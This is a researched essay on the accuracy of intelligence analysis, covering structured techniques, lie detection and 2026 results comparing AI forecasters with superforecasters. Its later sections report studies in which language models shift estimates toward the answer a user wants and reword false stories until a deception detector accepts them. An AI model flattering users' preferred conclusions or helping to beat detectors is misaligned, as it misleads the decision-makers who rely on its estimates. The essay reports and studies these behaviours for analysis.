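These figures assume that readers know which range each phrase covers. When the CIA's Sherman Kent asked his colleagues in 1951 what they had meant by "serious possibility" in an estimate they had written together, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that the Canadian forecasts were substantially less accurate if readers relied on their own interpretations of the words. Agencies could avoid this loss by printing the number, without improving their analysis.

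### Tests of structured techniques

Intelligence agencies have relied more on structured techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed it after studying how the agency had mishandled the defector Yuri Nosenko. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis. The analyst then favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

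Unlike Bayes' rule, this procedure doesn't count evidence in favour of a hypothesis. A hypothesis that four reports strongly support and one strongly contradicts will lose to one that explains almost nothing but faces only one mild objection. The procedure also has no step for base rates.

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reviews a trial with 50 British analysts, half of whom learned and used the technique. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a detainee belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and how common 12 traits were in it, so the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. Analysts who used the technique were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21. Random answers would have been off by 33.

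The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% in the group using the technique and 154% in the other. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) describes the technique's users as significantly more prone to this error, but with 25 people in each group the difference could be chance. The technique helped analysts recognise which traits were most informative, but it did not make their answers more accurate.

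The trial may understate the benefit of drawing a table, because 80% of the analysts who hadn't learned the technique drew a similar one anyway. Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and then averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

Dhami and colleagues also tested the table itself on 161 university students and staff. The layout Heuer recommended didn't reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports a belief, but putting the hypotheses in rows did. In a second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias to begin with. But the researchers had already labelled each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, so the study didn't test how well analysts do this labelling themselves. The CIA made its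 worst mistakes before the Iraq war in the labelling, such as deciding that the aluminium tubes were inconsistent with use in rockets.

Mandel and Tetlock complain that agencies adopted these techniques without testing them. When someone suggested experiments in 2010, Heuer replied that if a test didn't replicate how analysts used his method, he would "stick with my common sense judgment". His concern about realism was reasonable, but the agencies could have run realistic tests themselves.

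### Judging lies from behaviour

Analysts who interview defectors and spies also have to decide whether their sources are lying. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special aids or training, whether others were telling the truth. The participants were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, and police officers and other professionals did no better than students.

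People judged 47% of lies and 39% of true statements to be lies, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If an interviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a defector is lying, an impression that he looks dishonest should raise that probability only to about 55%.

Interviewers judge truthfulness better when they can compare a story with facts. In an experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, also published in 2006, some police trainees learned to question mock suspects in detail before revealing the evidence against them. A guilty suspect who doesn't know that police found his fingerprint in a room may deny having been there. The trained interviewers judged 85% of suspects correctly, and the untrained ones 56%. This was one small experiment, and the method requires evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. The CIA's offer to smuggle Aleksandr Zhomov out of the Soviet Union was a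 similar kind of test.

### Hidden acts and rare disasters

Few questions in these forecasting studies concerned something a government was actively hiding. Exceptions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012. The Good Judgment Project asked only about future events, on average 76 days before the question closed, and never about whether a country already had a secret weapons programme. Friedman and colleagues expect such questions to be easier than forecasts because the facts are already settled, but that seems doubtful when the country is working hard to conceal them. No one designed a deception around what these forecasters believed, as the British did with the Germans in 1944.

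An average score, like a simple count of correct answers, reveals very little about how well analysts forecast rare disasters. Suppose two analysts each make 1,000 weekly forecasts about a border, and one week ends in an attack. The first always says 0% and scores 0.00100. The second says 3% in every quiet week and 60% in the week of the attack, and scores 0.00106. The first analyst has the better, lower score, even though only the second gave a useful warning.

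Some analysts quoted by MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, object to scoring for a related reason. They argue that an early warning is more useful than a late one, even if the early one is less accurate. Their argument supports scoring warnings separately and taking timing into account, rather than abandoning scoring.

Even the Canadian analysts' ability to tell events that would happen from those that would not might not be enough to warn of surprise attacks. An area of 0.94 under the ROC curve corresponds to two bell curves about 2.2 standard deviations apart. With that separation, a warning service that allowed false alarms in 0.1% of quiet weeks would catch about 19 attacks in 100.

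## Measured accuracy of AI forecasters, and what has not been tested

In 2026, AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on public questions about politics, economics and technology. Few of those questions involved an opponent who was hiding or planting evidence. Researchers have studied AI and deception in separate, smaller experiments, often with weaker models.

### How an AI forecasting system works

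Most AI forecasting systems combine general-purpose language models, such as GPT or Claude, with a program that guides them through the research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one built by the company Cassi. Cassi's system splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information on each, and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. To forecast whether a country will attack its neighbour by June, such a system might look up how often similar military build-ups have ended in war and what both governments said this week.

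The forecasting website Metaculus runs simpler bots. It gives each model a news summary. Before stating a probability, the model must describe what will happen if nothing changes and how each answer could come about. Metaculus also tells the models that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is sound advice for most questions, but similar reasoning misled the CIA about Cuba in 1962.

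These systems also work quickly and consult many sources. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recounts how a system from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Few human forecasters would have had the time. AI systems therefore often work from more evidence than people do, so their scores don't measure how well they reason compared with people who have the same evidence.

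### The results of 2026

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are made from templates and public data, such as stock prices and counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events.

In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system ranked highest. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure was about 15%. An earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026, slightly later than it did.

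Metaculus compares bots with people who forecast at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season so far.

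| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a deficit of 20 points means, for example, that the bots gave the true answer a probability of about 49% when the professionals gave it 60%. A deficit of 0.26 points is negligible. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). But the contest was too small to show that they were equal, because the results are also compatible with the bots being roughly 6 points worse or better.

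The best individual professionals were still ahead. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans took the top two places and Preseen's bot came third. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. On 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027.

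### Objections to the claim of parity

ForecastBench last collected superforecasts in July 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for differences between those questions and the ones AI systems answer now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating account for much of their accuracy. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its criticism is fair, and the institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. Metaculus's contests largely avoid the problem of old forecasts, and their results also showed AI systems and human forecasters close to parity.

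A second objection is that systems can copy the market's forecast. ForecastBench's market questions come with a recent prediction-market price, which is already a good forecast. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much seeing the market price improves AI forecasters' scores. On ForecastBench's scale, always answering 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

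Cassi's system scored about 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two by themselves because others had singled them out before he did the analysis. Tested that way, each beats the price by more than luck would easily explain. The superforecasters had also seen the prices. Copying the prices therefore explains much of the typical entry's score, but probably not all of Cassi's.

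Conditional questions may be a more serious weakness for governments. A minister wants to know how likely an attack is if the army mobilises, and if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the institute found AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test and also using a strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see the effect.

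Alexander also points out that human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. A single miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that base rates are a poor guide when a field is changing quickly. Forecasters could make the same error with surprise attacks that depend on a new method.

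### Whether parity marks a ceiling

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They think people are already close to the limit of accuracy because most of the remaining error is irreducible. Parity in 2026 is consistent with their prediction, but it would also occur if a steadily improving system were just passing the human level.

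When two forecasters have the same score, the score alone doesn't show whether a better reasoner could have beaten them with the same evidence. Suppose both give every event in a set a 30% chance, and 30% of the events happen. Each has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. If the evidence gives no way to tell the events apart, nobody can do better. But if a better reasoner could see that half of the events had a 60% chance and the rest had none, the best possible score would be 0.12.

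Several details suggest that the bots haven't reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. In Metaculus's spring contest, the best single bot was 4.5 points behind the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind. If that difference wasn't luck, the other bots' forecasts contained information that the best bot's lacked. De Neufville notes that bots still can't read some web pages and sometimes misapply probability. Researchers could test for a limit by averaging the bots' forecasts with the professionals'. If the average reliably beat both groups, neither could have been at the limit.

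The best evidence will come from later models. If they become much better at other tasks but only match the professionals at forecasting for years, Kapoor and Narayanan will probably be right about these questions. That limit would apply to forecasters who use public information, and a government with a spy in the enemy's headquarters could still do better.

### AI systems as judges of lies

Unaided people are barely better than chance at recognising lies, so even a modestly accurate AI system could improve on them. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judge recordings of people in 12 studies. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends. In one test that used interviews and a realistic proportion of liars, it was right only 15.9% of the time,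 although people had scored over 70% on such interviews.

The model's main problem was that it called too many people liars. In one of the studies, it recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*), so it called 80.5% of honest people liars. An accusation from this model had a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 and was almost worthless as evidence.

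Models trained specifically to detect lies do better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models that judged written or transcribed statements. The models' average accuracy was 74.4%. Large language models did slightly worse than simpler methods, perhaps because researchers had mostly prompted them rather than trained them for the task. Accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset.

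Trained people who score statements by hand reach about 70% accuracy, so Loconte and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 70% to 75%. But the ceiling may reflect limits of the research. Only one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could verify, and many studied fake product reviews. The search for studies also ended in March 2025, so it missed the much stronger models released since.

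If a detector correctly identifies 74.4% of lies and 74.4% of truths, a "lie" result has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. That result would raise the probability that a defector is lying from 50% to 74%. If an agency screened a thousand informants, ten of whom were lying, the detector would flag about seven of the liars and 253 honest people.

Liars can also use AI. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and a language model to reword false stories until a trained detector classified them as truthful, with up to ten attempts and the detector's verdict shown after each. The model succeeded with 90.6% of the lies and the people with 52.7%. Someone posing as a defector wouldn't usually see the verdicts, but a spy agency that obtained a copy of the detector could use it to test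 and revise its agent's story, much as British planners adjusted their deceptions after reading German messages.

### Planted and conflicting evidence

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would believe false claims backed by fabricated evidence. One AI drafted the evidence, another looked for weaknesses, and a third rewrote it to remove them. Seven models, including GPT-5, then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The fabricated evidence raised their ratings by 93% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91.

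Some of that increase was reasonable, because human experts found 89.5% of the evidence credible, and credible evidence should usually raise belief in a claim. The error was failing to account for how easily someone could have forged it. The ratings rose less when another model first examined what a deceiver might gain from the evidence and issued a warning. Such a warning is useful only if it lowers belief in forgeries more than in genuine reports; otherwise it would repeat Angleton's mistake of doubting both.

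*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested small language models on conflicting sources. Zhang gave the models reports from four programs that detect attacks on computer networks, then made some of the programs report falsely. The table shows how often two of the models correctly identified the traffic.

| Programs giving false reports | Model alone | Model with an independent check |
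|---|---|---|
| None | 97–100% | 100% |
| One of four | 50–72% | 100% |
| Two of four | 16–34% | 89–92% |
| Three of four | 0–8% | 84–88% |

When one report was false, the models mostly refused to answer rather than accept it. A simple formula that weighted each program by its past reliability was right 98% of the time, so the evidence was good enough to find the answer, and the models reasoned poorly from it. With three false reports, the formula was right only 7% of the time.

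The independent check compared the raw network data with known examples, so the false reports couldn't affect it. Used alone, it identified all the traffic correctly. The models therefore recovered from three false reports because they had better evidence, not because they weighed the four programs' reports more cleverly. When Zhang corrupted the check as well, the models repeated its errors. Stronger models would probably weigh the reports better, but they would still need evidence that the deceiver didn't control.

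*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found that the most accurate models under neutral instructions were often the most likely to shift their estimates toward the result a user wanted. This is a risk for analysts who work with AI, and it means that a leader like Stalin could get the answer he preferred from such a model without frightening anyone.

These experiments differ greatly from the case of a double agent run over several years. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes verification as the stage most critical to reliable intelligence and the least explored in the research it covers. It found no paper that proposed a complete system for checking sources against each other, tracing their origins and detecting planted material.

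### Testing a model on past surprises

The most direct test would give a model the intelligence available before a surprise attack and ask it to predict what would happen. But a current model's training data includes hundreds of accounts of how Pearl Harbor and Barbarossa turned out. Telling the model to ignore the outcome is unlikely to work, since even people who had read one sentence giving the outcome of the Gurkha war couldn't ignore it. Changing the names wouldn't help much either, because a model could still identify Pearl Harbor from a fleet in harbour, a deadline in late November and an order to burn codes.

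Even partial recognition would distort the results. A model that could predict 40 of 100 attacks from the evidence alone would appear to predict 70 if it recognised half the cases and always got those right.

The selection of documents can also reveal the outcome if historians chose them after learning which ones mattered. A fair test would include routine reports and many crises that ended peacefully. It would use events from after the model's training and block searches that could return later articles.

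The Financial Times came close to this with a much easier subject, past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, which wasn't trying to deceive anyone. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper tested an AI system on decisions going back to November 2024, with controls to keep out later knowledge. Good Judgment reports that the system did as well as the market, partly by relying on market prices, and that superforecasters did better. An intelligence agency could run a harder version using its own files on recent crises, and compare the model with analysts who had seen the same documents.

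### Opponents who react to predictions

Brenner argues that political forecasts will remain less accurate than weather forecasts because governments, unlike the weather, react to what others do in response to a forecast.

The 2026 contests hardly test this argument. They show that AI systems forecast about as well as people, who face the same feedback, but not that either forecasts well in absolute terms. Also, few of the outcomes would have changed because of a bot's forecast.

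A founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months of betting on prediction markets. He didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

Some forecasts are still useful despite feedback, because an opponent can react only to what it notices. The Japanese didn't know that American codebreakers had predicted the attack on Midway, so they went ahead with it. A forecaster can also take the reaction into account, but sometimes no single number will be right. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance if the defender does nothing and a 10% chance if it mobilises, and the defender will mobilise whenever the forecast is 50% or more. Any forecast of 50% or more would then reduce the chance to 10%, and any lower forecast would leave it at 60%.

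The forecaster can solve this problem by giving the defender both numbers. But these are conditional forecasts, which AI systems did worse on when last tested. To estimate them, the forecaster also has to judge how the opponent would interpret the mobilisation, and the opponent may not yet have decided how to respond.
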